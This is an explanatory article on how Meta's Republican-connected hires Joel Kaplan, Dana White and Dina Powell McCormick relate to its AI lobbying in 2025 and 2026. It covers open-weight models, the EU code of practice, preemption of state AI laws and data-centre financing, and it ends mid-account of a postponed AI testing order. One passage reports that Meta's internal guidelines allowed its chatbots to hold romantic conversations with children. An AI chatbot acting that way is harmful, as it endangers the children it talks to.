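# Joel Kaplan, Dana White and Dina Powell McCormick at Meta: Republican-connected leadership and the company's AI policy, 2025 to 2026

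## The three appointments of early 2025

Meta Platforms is the US company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It earns its money mainly from advertising, but also develops large artificial intelligence (AI) models and builds the data centres that run them. Between January and April 2025, Meta announced senior posts for three people with Republican connections. Joel Kaplan, a former official in George W. Bush's White House, became chief global affairs officer, in charge of policy and communications. Dana White, who runs the Ultimate Fighting Championship (UFC) and had campaigned for Donald Trump, joined the board of directors, as did Dina Powell McCormick, a banker who had advised Trump during his first term. Much of the press treated the appointments as an effort to win over the new administration. Whether they changed what Meta wanted from AI policy is harder to establish,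 and depends partly on how much people in these posts can decide.

About 3.58 billion people used at least one of Meta's apps on an average day in December 2025, according to the *Proxy Statement* (2026) that Meta sent its shareholders before their annual meeting. The head of policy at such a company directs its lobbying, speaks for it to governments and takes part in internal arguments over its rules, including what users may post. The job carries a good deal of influence, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, can overrule whoever holds it. The proxy statement lists the chief legal officer, but not Kaplan, among the executive officers, the senior managers whom the board designates.

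Directors are less involved in daily decisions than executives. They oversee strategy and risk, and the full board met eight times in 2025. Meta's list of duties for the board's three standing committees includes checking that its generative AI products comply with the law, but nothing about lobbying or public policy.

Zuckerberg's control of the shareholder vote further limits a director's freedom to act. Shareholders elect the whole board every year. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, and Zuckerberg controls 99.8 per cent of Class B. In April 2026 he held roughly 13 per cent of all Meta's shares and 60.8 per cent of the votes, enough to elect or reject any director on his own. Nasdaq classes such a firm as a "controlled company" and does not require a majority of its directors to be independent, though Meta has chosen to have such a majority.

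Meta's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports that a shareholder proposal to change the two-class share structure drew 1.29 billion votes in favour and 3.70 billion against at the May 2025 annual meeting. Zuckerberg holds about 3.4 billion votes. If he voted them against the proposal, it failed even though roughly four-fifths of the other votes were in favour. A new director who disagreed with him about AI could argue the point or resign, but could not get the shareholders to overrule him. To change anything at Meta, White or Powell McCormick would have had to persuade him or work through people they knew outside the company.

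Meta had reasons to want people with Republican connections in January 2025. Facebook had suspended Trump's account in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol, and Trump had later threatened to jail Zuckerberg. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, was suing Meta in a case that could have forced it to give up Instagram and WhatsApp. After Trump won the November 2024 election, Zuckerberg dined with him at his Mar-a-Lago club and brought him a pair of Meta's smart glasses, according to Semafor's *Meta will appoint Republican Joel Kaplan to lead global policy team* (2025). Meta also gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Zuckerberg and his wife bought a $23 million house in Washington, according to Gerut's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta Platforms adds former Trump advisor to the board* (2025).

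### Kaplan replaces Clegg

Kaplan joined the company in 2011, after serving as deputy chief of staff in the Bush White House. By 2024 he was its most prominent Republican and deputy to Nick Clegg, the president of global affairs. Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister and leader of the Liberal Democrats, had joined in 2018, when Facebook was still dealing with the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy improperly obtained data from 50 million user profiles. He regained some goodwill with foreign governments and increased the company's influence in Brussels, including over AI rules. On 2 January 2025, eighteen days before Trump's inauguration, Semafor reported that Clegg was stepping down and Kaplan would replace him.

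Kaplan and Clegg differed sharply on political speech. Kaplan had been one of the most forceful opponents of restricting it inside Meta, and had argued to colleagues that restrictions would mute conservatives more than others. When asked about policing online speech in September 2024, Clegg replied, "We unavoidably have to." That autumn he also called Elon Musk, by then close to Trump, a "puppet master" who had turned the social network X into a partisan hobby horse. It would have been awkward for Clegg to represent Meta to the incoming administration.

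Still, Kaplan was promoted from within Meta. Zuckerberg credited him with "leading our policy work for many years", and other Republicans already held senior posts near Zuckerberg. Kevin Martin, whom Bush had appointed to the Federal Communications Commission, moved up to vice president of global public policy in the same reshuffle. Jennifer Newstead, the general counsel, had been the State Department's top legal adviser during Trump's first term. Colleagues had also long assumed that Clegg would return to British politics, and Kaplan, his deputy, was an obvious successor. So Kaplan might well have eventually got the job under a President Harris too, and the election most plausibly explains the timing of his promotion.

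### White joins the board

The board elected White on 30 December 2024, according to Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024), and Meta announced the election on 6 January 2025. John Elkann and Charlie Songhurst joined the board with him. Elkann heads the investment company Exor and chairs the carmakers Ferrari and Stellantis. Songhurst is a technology investor who once ran corporate strategy at Microsoft.

White's tie to Trump goes back to 2001, when Trump gave the struggling UFC a venue at his Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City. White spoke in support of Trump's campaigns in 2016, 2020 and 2024, as Silicon UK's *Meta Appoints Trump Friend To Board* recounts. Nine days before the 2024 vote he appeared at Trump's rally in Madison Square Garden, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported. He also helped to put Trump in front of the young men who follow cage fighting, according to MacLellan (2025), in *Is your company's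 board 'Trump friendly'?*

White has little known connection with AI. In Meta's announcement (2025), he called himself "a huge believer that social media and AI are the future". ESPN reported in October 2024 that he had talked with Zuckerberg about using AI to improve the UFC's fighter rankings, and OPB's *Meta taps Trump ally and UFC CEO Dana White* (2025) repeated the report. Before Meta, he had never sat on a company board outside the UFC.

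White at first sat on no committee, according to Fintool's *Dana White*, a summary that draws on the 2025 proxy statement. The board set up a risk and strategy committee in June 2025, and by the following April White was one of its four members, according to Meta's filings, alongside Songhurst, the chair, and the investors Marc Andreessen and John Arnold. The committee reviews the company's strategic priorities, technology and partnerships and weighs growth plans against risk, so Meta's AI plans would naturally come before it. But it met only twice in 2025, and the audit and privacy committee, on which White does not sit, oversees the legal compliance of Meta's AI products.

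Meta reported that every sitting director except White and Elkann attended at least 75 per cent of their board and committee meetings in 2025. White and Elkann attended at least 70 per cent "due to unavoidable conflicts". White had eight board meetings and two committee meetings, so he would have attended seven of the ten.

White's pay for the year was $1,723,000, nearly all of it in shares. He received more than most longer-serving directors, who got about $500,000, because Meta gives every new director one-time share grants. Elkann and Songhurst received almost the same amount as White. The UFC bought advertising from Meta, and Meta paid the UFC under a sponsorship agreement. The board considered both arrangements and concluded that they did not compromise White's independence.

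White won 99.6 per cent of the votes cast in May 2025. A year later, on figures reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, his share fell to 91.4 per cent as withheld votes rose from about 20 million to 427 million. Support fell much further among shareholders other than Zuckerberg. *Meta AGM Results* puts it at 72.5 per cent in 2026 without Zuckerberg's shares, and the same subtraction for 2025 gives about 99 per cent. White's attendance is a likelier cause than his politics, since investors commonly vote against directors whose attendance is below 75 per cent, and Elkann, the only other director below that mark, received even less support. White's closeness to Trump was also just as well known in 2025, when shareholders withheld very few votes.

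### Powell McCormick and the charge of courting Trump

Powell McCormick had a much longer record in government. She worked on presidential appointments in the Bush White House from 2001 to 2005 and was an assistant secretary of state under Condoleezza Rice until 2007. She then spent most of the next sixteen years at the bank Goldman Sachs, where she ran its foundation and later its investment banking for governments and their funds. Between those roles, she was Trump's deputy national security adviser in 2017 and 2018. By 2025 she was a senior executive at BDT & MSD Partners, an advisory and investment firm. Her husband, David McCormick, is a Republican senator from Pennsylvania.

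On 11 April, Meta (2025) announced the election of Dina Powell McCormick and Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, to its board. Both took their seats on 15 April. Shareholders approved Powell McCormick in May with fewer votes withheld than for any of the other fourteen directors. She served until December, shortly before she became Meta's president.

Meta gave business reasons for these choices. Zuckerberg said that White, Elkann and Songhurst would help with the "massive opportunities ahead with AI, wearables and the future of human connection", and praised Powell McCormick for her work on economic development and with entrepreneurs. Journalists quickly offered another explanation. ABC News' *Meta adds three board members including UFC boss Dana White* suggested that White's seat could be Zuckerberg's latest move to mend relations with Trump. Gerut pointed out that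 Powell McCormick's election came days before the FTC's case against Meta was due in court.

Corporate governance specialists disagreed about whether such a motive would be bad. Jason Schloetzer of Georgetown University told MacLellan that a director whose views match those of the government agencies that could act against Meta may lower its political risk, and that choosing White made sense. Charles Elson, the founding director of a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thought a person's politics should have no bearing on a board seat. Nell Minow, a governance adviser, objected less because of Trump than because she thought Zuckerberg had filled the board with "cheerleaders, rather than overseers".

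The business reasons do not explain White's and Powell McCormick's appointments equally well. The mention of AI in White's case looks like wording written to cover three people at once. When Meta had to justify his nomination individually in its 2026 proxy statement, it cited brand building, user engagement and digital distribution but not AI, which it did cite for Songhurst. White's appointment also has a personal explanation, since Zuckerberg is devoted to mixed martial arts and was already friendly with White. In Powell McCormick's case, the official account partly supports the political explanation, because her own statement on joining named "finance, government and economic development" as the experience she would bring.

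Meta had recruited former officials before. Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, is a former deputy Treasury secretary who joined the board in 2020, and Meta lists public policy among his qualifications. Other companies also recruit former officials. Greg Selker said in Boyden's *Meta Sees Red Agenda* that directors with a government background can help a firm deal with federal contracts and regulation and influence policy.

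No document has surfaced in which Zuckerberg gives Trump as the reason. Meta told the securities regulator that White's selection involved no arrangement or understanding with any other person, but this is a standard legal disclosure and would not cover a hope of gaining Trump's goodwill. Given the dinner, the donation and the dates, it seems likely that access to Trump influenced both choices, and White's more, because his other qualifications were weaker. White did have that access, as Trump showed in April 2025 when he said publicly that a call from White, unrelated to Meta, had led him to raise a Russian-American prisoner's case with Vladimir Putin, who released her.

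### Two early tests

On 7 January 2025, the day after Meta announced White's election, Kaplan announced that the company would loosen its content moderation. It would end its outside fact-checking programme in the United States, let users attach corrective notes to posts instead, and relax its rules on hateful speech. Bloomberg's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* later listed these steps and the end of Meta's diversity initiatives among Zuckerberg's efforts to court Trump that year. Bloomberg's phrase "eliminating hate speech rules" overstates the change, because Meta's 2026 proxy statement still described a policy against hateful conduct as central to its moderation.

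The new policy was close to what Kaplan had long argued for, and it is the best early evidence that his promotion mattered, though how much is less clear. The announcement came five days after the news of his promotion, which is too little time to redesign a company's moderation, so the planning almost certainly began while Clegg was still in charge. Zuckerberg could have ordered the change no matter who ran policy. But Kaplan could present it as his own conviction, while Clegg, as the company's chief spokesman, would have had to defend roughly the opposite of what he had said four months earlier. White had been a director for eight days and can hardly have influenced the policy.

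The antitrust case also tested whether the new ties would bring Meta any relief from the government. The FTC accused Meta of holding an illegal monopoly in personal social networking and protecting it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp before they could become serious rivals. The suit dated from 2020 and followed an investigation that began in Trump's first term (Michigan Public, 2025). By April 2025 Trump was back in office, Kaplan had run Meta's policy work for three months and White had been a director for slightly longer. The FTC took the case to trial anyway, in the same week that Powell McCormick joined the board.

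The trial ended in late May, and Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November (Ortutay, 2025, *Meta prevails in historic FTC antitrust case*). *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Skadden, explains that the statute let the FTC seek an order only against conduct that "currently violates the law or imminently will". The FTC therefore had to prove that Meta held monopoly power at the time of the ruling, not just in the 2010s. Boasberg found that Facebook and Instagram had changed greatly and now competed with TikTok and YouTube. His reasoning had nothing to do with politics, and Meta would very probably have won the same judgment with Clegg in his old job and neither new director on the board.

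Political ties could more easily have affected the FTC's own choices, such as whether to settle before trial or appeal after losing. After the ruling, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Justin Teresi said an appeal would surprise him, given the poor odds. The FTC announced one on 20 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). In its statement, the agency said the "Trump-Vance FTC" would "continue fighting its historic case against Meta". It was still pressing the appeals court to revive the case in October 2026, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). The appeal is fairly strong evidence that a year of courting the administration had not won Meta general protection. It is weaker evidence about AI, where the administration had no five-year-old lawsuit to defend and often wanted the same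 things as the industry.

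## Meta's AI policy positions in 2025, under Kaplan

Meta and the new administration agreed on most AI issues from the start, which makes Kaplan's own influence hard to isolate. He took over policy in the month Trump took office, and any head of policy would have adjusted Meta's requests to the new president. Rival AI companies offer a comparison, since they faced the same administration without making appointments like Meta's. Where they asked for the same things as Meta, Kaplan's promotion probably made little difference. The comparison is imperfect, partly because Kaplan presumably helped shape Meta's earlier positions as Clegg's deputy.

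### Clegg's record

Under Clegg, Meta's most distinctive AI policy was its defence of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta calls its Llama models "open source", although it attaches conditions to their use. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Clegg said talk of AI threatening humanity had "run ahead of the technology", according to LBC's *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'* (2023).

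Three days after that release, Meta and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to let independent experts do some of their security testing, to report flaws publicly and to watermark AI-made images. Yao reported in *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (2023) that Clegg was among the executives who met Biden. Meta gave up little by making these promises. O'Brien and Miller (2023) pointed out in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

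Meta set out its views at length in March 2024, in comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that was studying the risks of open-weight models. Meta (2024) argued that outsiders find flaws in open models faster, that thieves can steal closed models anyway, and that American limits on open release would leave other countries to set the world's standard. It also left itself room to withhold models, writing that some might be too risky to release and others too expensive to give away.

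In that filing, Meta asked the government to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had created to test advanced models, and to speed up its work. It supported bipartisan federal legislation to keep AI rules consistent across the states, but opposed "hard law" until common technical standards existed. It accused the European Union of trying to "regulate first and understand later" and asked Washington to protect American companies from unfair treatment abroad. Meta was therefore already asking for help against foreign regulators while Clegg ran its policy work and a Democrat was president.

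Later that year, Meta opposed California's bill SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote to the bill's author that it placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google also opposed the bill, warning that it would make California one of the world's worst places to develop AI, according to Local News Matters. The bill's opponents included Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it.

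Meta did not join the EU's AI Pact, a set of voluntary pledges to start applying the AI Act early. More than a hundred companies had signed by 25 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as Cuthbertson noted in *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* (2024). Meta welcomed harmonised EU rules, said it was focusing on complying with the Act itself, and did not rule out joining the pact later, according to AppleInsider's *Apple, Meta ignore EU artificial intelligence regulatory initiative for now*.

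Clegg's last major step came in November 2024, when Meta opened Llama to US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) presented this as a way to keep American models ahead of Chinese ones. He published the post the day before the presidential election, so it was not a response to Trump's victory. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that Anthropic made its Claude models available to US defence and intelligence agencies at about the same time, through the software company Palantir.

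Most of Meta's positions in 2025 followed from these earlier ones:

| Issue | Under Clegg | In 2025 | Change | Rivals in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Against legal limits | Against legal limits and export controls | Same, with more stress on China | Mistral also defended open models |
| Federal safety work | For funding the AI Safety Institute | No mention of "safety" in the Action Plan submission | Earlier request dropped | OpenAI and Google used the word once each |
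| Copyright | AI is a creative tool like a camera | Wanted a presidential order declaring training fair use | Firmer, with a new request | OpenAI and Google also argued for fair use |
| State AI laws | Against SB 1047, for consistent federal standards | For preemption | Firmer | OpenAI and Google also asked for preemption |
| Voluntary EU commitments | Did not sign the AI Pact | Refused the code of practice | Same, in much firmer language | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the code |
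| Government use of Llama | Open to US security agencies | Extended to more allies and promoted across federal agencies | Same, but wider | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI joined the same federal programme |

### The AI Action Plan

Soon after taking office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and asked for public comments on a new AI Action Plan by 15 March 2025. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta devoted most of its submission to open-weight models. It argued that export controls on these models would let Chinese companies such as DeepSeek set the standard on which everyone else builds. DeepSeek's cheap open models had startled the industry that January, but Meta had made much the same argument in 2024, before DeepSeek was widely known. Meta's submission did not mention, as Platformer did, that researchers had already used Llama to build applications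 for the Chinese military.

Meta also wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible and warned that differing state rules would raise costs, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. On copyright, it asked Trump to declare by executive order that training AI on publicly available data is fair use, which under American law permits some copying without the owner's consent. OpenAI and Google also argued for fair use. Asking for an order was a bolder way to pursue an existing aim, but its legal value was doubtful because courts decide what counts as fair use and a president cannot bind them.

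The clearest break with the Clegg period was that Meta's submission never used the word "safety", by Platformer's count. Meta therefore cannot have repeated its request from a year earlier that the government fund the AI Safety Institute, at least not by name.

Meta would probably have dropped the subject under any head of policy who wanted a hearing from this White House, not just Kaplan. OpenAI and Google used the word only once each, in submissions of more than a dozen pages. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris in February that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, which gave companies seeking favours an obvious reason to avoid the term. However, Anthropic still referred to the institute, so an AI company could mention it without much apparent danger.

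The administration published the plan on 23 July. It supported open-source AI and called for federal funding decisions to consider how states regulated the technology, according to a summary of the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Meta got much of what it wanted on open models, but not the order it wanted on fair use. It is unclear how much Meta's lobbying contributed, because officials who wanted to outcompete China and reduce regulation had their own reasons to favour American open models.

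Meta's support for open weights did not commit it to releasing its best models. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reported that Meta later built Muse Spark, a proprietary system, and returned to open releases in August 2026 with smaller models trained to learn from it. Fortune suggested that Meta was trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Competition explains these changes better than anything that happened in its policy office, and the 2024 filing had already allowed for them.

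### Llama in government

On 22 September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for the federal government, announced an arrangement for agencies to use Llama. The GSA (2025) presented it as part of OneGov, a programme that spares each agency from negotiating separately with suppliers. Llama is free for anyone to download, so the GSA had nothing to negotiate. Its role was to check that the models met federal requirements and to make access consistent (GSA, 2025; Meta, *Accelerating AI Adoption Across the Federal Government*, 2025).

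The arrangement gave Meta official approval and perhaps more users, but no payment for the models and no advantage over its competitors. OpenAI was already offering ChatGPT to agencies for $1 a year, and three days after Meta's arrangement, Elon Musk's company xAI undercut it at 42 cents per organisation, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). Anthropic and Google had agreements too. Anthropic had asked for more government testing of AI and tighter controls on chip exports, so suppliers did not need to share all of the administration's views to join the programme.

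Kaplan announced a second expansion that month. Meta had given Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand access to Llama for national security work in late 2024. In *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*, Kaplan (2025) extended that access to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union.

The post shows that Kaplan followed Clegg closely on this issue. He repeated, almost word for word, Clegg's sentence about countries' duty to use AI ethically and in line with international law. He also kept Clegg's reference to a declaration on responsible military AI that the United States had promoted under Biden. He mainly added an endorsement of Trump's Action Plan and a promise to consult the US government before adding more countries. Meta would very likely have done the same under Clegg, perhaps with less praise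 for the Trump administration.

### The EU code of practice

Meta's tone changed most towards Europe. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and the European Commission had a voluntary code of practice drawn up to help them show that they comply. In February 2025, while the code was still a draft, Kaplan said it would impose "unworkable and technically infeasible requirements", as Nover reported in *Silicon Valley and Washington push back against Europe*. Google's Kent Walker also called the code a "step in the wrong direction".

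On 18 July, eight days after the Commission published the final version of the code, Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign it. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote in a statement that Kroet quoted in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He objected mainly that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that went well beyond the Act. He also argued that it would hold back the development and use of AI in Europe. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms won't sign EU's AI code, Kaplan says* reports that he cited in support a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Siemens and SAP, had asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock". That letter concerned the timing of the AI Act, so signing it did not commit those businesses to refusing the code.

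The Commission, by contrast, had presented the code as a way for companies to reduce paperwork and gain more legal certainty than they would by proving compliance in other ways. It had also declined a request from Mistral and other European AI companies to delay the Act by two years, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Although Meta refused to sign the code, it still had to comply with the Act and convince regulators of its compliance in some other way.

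A week before Kaplan's announcement, OpenAI had said it would sign. Google and Anthropic had not yet announced a decision, but both signed within weeks, as did Microsoft and Amazon. Google is the most useful comparison because it had publicly attacked the draft and still signed the final text. Something specific to Meta must explain its refusal.

Kaplan's promotion may partly explain the refusal. Clegg had spent years building goodwill in Brussels and had left open the possibility of joining the AI Pact, whereas Kaplan told the Commission publicly that its whole approach was wrong. But Meta had also stayed out of the Pact under Clegg when the same large rivals joined. Its reliance on open weights may also matter, because a developer cannot easily monitor or withdraw a model that others have downloaded, which makes duties that continue after release harder to meet. Clegg might well have refused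 too, though probably in quieter terms. Still, of Meta's AI decisions in 2025, this is the one that a different head of policy could most plausibly have made differently.

Meta also appealed to Washington more publicly. In January, when he announced the looser moderation rules, Zuckerberg said Meta would work with Trump to resist foreign governments that targeted American companies. In April the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms that is separate from the AI Act. Kaplan replied that the changes the Commission demanded amounted to a tariff on Meta, a comparison likely to appeal to a president who was then fighting over trade. Meta had first asked for protection in Clegg's time, but now the administration shared its complaint, and Meta was willing to make that complaint part of a public dispute between governments.

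### State laws and Republican opposition

In the United States, Meta mainly wanted preemption, meaning federal action that overrides state laws. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that Meta used its Action Plan submission to request preemption of state laws "that conflict with the Administration's pro-innovation agenda". This was firmer than Meta's 2024 request for consistent standards, and the company no longer tied the idea to bipartisan legislation. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made similar requests. Amazon complained about differing state rules but did not explicitly ask for preemption, and Microsoft and Anthropic did not raise the subject.

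In May, House Republicans went further and put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's main tax and spending bill. Congress normally replaces the state laws it overrides with a federal rule, but this provision would have blocked them without one. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband funding so that it could count as a budget measure and pass with a simple majority. States would have had to accept the moratorium to get the money.

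Meta supported the moratorium through outside groups. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta had backed with tens of millions of dollars, told reporters it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the moratorium. The trade association INCOMPAS lobbied for it on behalf of members including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. A consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz were the most aggressive companies in fighting state AI safety laws. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying across all subjects in 2025, more than any other company.

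This campaign can be explained without Kaplan. Meta had fought SB 1047 when Clegg was in charge. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, who had worked for Bill Clinton, also publicly supported preemption. One lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium came more from Andreessen Horowitz than from the largest technology companies. That firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, had been on Meta's board since 2008. If a director encouraged Meta's enthusiasm, it is much more likely to have been Andreessen than White, who has no known record on the subject. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium as "far too blunt an instrument".

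The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened it to five years and exempted some child safety laws. She then abandoned the deal and proposed the amendment that removed the moratorium. Perrigo and Chow (2025), in *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation*, quote her warning that the moratorium could let "Big Tech" keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky also resisted it. The final margin exaggerates the opposition, since the provision's Republican supporters gave up once they lacked the votes. But with Democrats nearly united against it, a few Republicans were enough to defeat it, despite Meta's connections in their party.

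Hawley became a more direct opponent in August, when he opened an inquiry the day after Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta said it had removed the passages. The episode shows why hiring well-connected Republicans had limited value in Congress. Some Republican senators wanted less regulation of AI, while others saw Meta as a danger to children, and Kaplan's background gave him no obvious influence over the second group.

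By late August, Meta, OpenAI and Google were lobbying the White House and Congress for another attempt to block state AI rules, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025), and Meta was also putting money into super PACs to influence state elections. California nonetheless enacted SB 53, a law on advanced AI, in September.

On 11 December, Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order against state AI laws (Arroyo, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states with "onerous" rules, according to The Record's *Trump signs executive order on 'national framework' for AI regulation*.

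The order was close to what Meta had requested in March, but OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had made similar requests. Trump's technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios had also supported the failed moratorium (Bloomberg, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill*, 2025). With that much support inside and outside the White House, Trump would probably have signed something similar even if Clegg had still been running Meta's policy work. The order also had limited legal force, because a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order. SB 53 and the others remained in force unless a court or Congress overturned them.

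## Powell McCormick as president and Meta's access to the White House in 2026

Powell McCormick resigned from Meta's board in December 2025, the same month Trump signed his order against state AI laws. On 12 January 2026 Meta announced that she was returning as president and vice chairman, a full-time job in which she reports to Zuckerberg. Over the following months the administration began to consider federal oversight of the most advanced AI models, and Meta tried, largely successfully, to keep that oversight light. Nearly all the reporting on how it did so concerns Zuckerberg's own conversations with Trump and other powerful people. Powell McCormick's work is easier to see in the building and financing of data centres.

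### From director to president

Meta announced that Powell McCormick would help run the company, work with the teams that build data centres so that their spending met Meta's goals and benefited local economies, and look for new partners to supply long-term capital. Zuckerberg wrote separately that she would focus on "partnering with governments and sovereigns" to build and finance AI infrastructure, according to Axios' *Meta taps Dina Powell McCormick as president and vice chairman*. "Sovereigns" presumably referred to sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states and which she knew from her years at Goldman Sachs.

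Trump wrote on Truth Social that Powell McCormick was "a great choice by Mark Z!!!" and had served his first administration with distinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dina Powell McCormick, former Trump official and Dave McCormick’s wife* said her appointment as Meta's president suggested that the company wanted closer ties with the federal government as it developed AI.

That is probably right, but Meta did not put her in charge of lobbying, which remained Kaplan's job. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, praised her as a banker in comments to Axios. The FTC still announced its antitrust appeal eight days after Trump's praise.

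### Meta Compute

Powell McCormick co-leads Meta Compute, the division that manages construction of the company's AI infrastructure (Austin, 2026, *Why Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick to help sell its vision*). Large AI models run on many thousands of specialised chips, which Meta has to house, cool and supply with electricity. To open a new data centre, it needs a large site, planning and environmental permits, and a power supply, which may require new generating plants and transmission lines. Local authorities usually decide how the land is used, and state regulators often have to approve what a utility builds for such a customer and who pays for it. These decisions can take years, even for a very rich company.

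Platformer puts the cost of Meta's project in Richland Parish, Louisiana, at $50 billion and its eventual area at about six square miles, and says it is projected to use seven times as much energy as New Orleans. Zuckerberg has held the project up as a model for "community compacts" with the places where Meta builds, and says the company's investment supported $50,000 bonuses for local teachers in 2026. Platformer called this hypocritical, citing a New York Times report that putting the project together involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements.

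Meta also needs outside investment. By late May it expected to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely for AI. Austin puts that at 55 per cent of its estimated revenue for the year. Meta's shares fell by 9 per cent after it raised the forecast, which helps to explain the interest in outside partners. An investor can pay for part of a data centre and recover the money from Meta's rent, so Meta does not have to provide all the cash upfront.

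Powell McCormick helps oversee Meta's commitment to invest more than $600 billion in US AI infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Dina Powell McCormick*. At the top of its 2026 spending range, Meta would need just over four years to spend that much, even if every dollar went to American projects. She inherited much of the programme. Zuckerberg gave Trump the $600 billion figure at a White House dinner in September 2025, when she was only a director, and Meta announced the Louisiana project in December 2024, before she held any post at the company.

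Her part in individual deals is hard to trace. Austin profiled her more than four months into the job and credited her with no particular financing or data centre agreement, but did describe her promotion of the programme in Washington. In April Powell McCormick co-hosted a lunch there for Meta, with guests including Trump's former aides Kellyanne Conway and Sean Spicer. She told the guests that the country needed "250 gigawatts of power" and 500,000 new electricians within two years. She also interviewed John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, on stage. Soon afterwards she joined Melania Trump and Queen Camilla at a White House event where students tried Meta's headsets and AI glasses. Such events may make later negotiations for power or capital easier.

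### Her husband's seat in the Senate

The work of her husband, Senator David McCormick, overlaps with hers. In July 2025 he convened an AI summit in Pittsburgh at which companies announced billions of dollars in planned projects for Pennsylvania. He also sits on the Senate Banking Committee and its digital assets subcommittee, which oversees cryptocurrency. Meta abandoned its cryptocurrency business in 2022 and has reportedly considered returning to it.

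When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked about Senator Dave McCormick's possible conflicts of interest, a spokesperson replied that he would "continue to comply with all U.S. Senate ethics rules" but did not offer to have him step aside from any decision. Those rules would still leave him a lot of freedom. Senate Rule 37 bars members from advancing legislation mainly to enrich themselves, their families or a small class to which they belong, and a general bill on AI or energy permits would rarely meet that description. The Inquirer did not report any favour he had done for Meta. But he can vote on measures worth a great deal to a company his wife helps to run, and the public has little to rely on besides his office's assurance.

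Powell McCormick also kept a seat on the advisory board of her former firm, BDT & MSD. That could create a smaller conflict of interest if the firm sought to finance Meta's projects.

### The order on testing AI models

In March 2026 Zuckerberg joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The council cannot make rules, and Zuckerberg could already reach Trump without it, as the fight over AI testing soon showed.

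The fight followed the debut of Mythos, an Anthropic model so capable at hacking that the company restricted its release. Officials spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which AI companies could voluntarily give national security agencies their most advanced models for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated that they supported it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it while executives were travelling to Washington for the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

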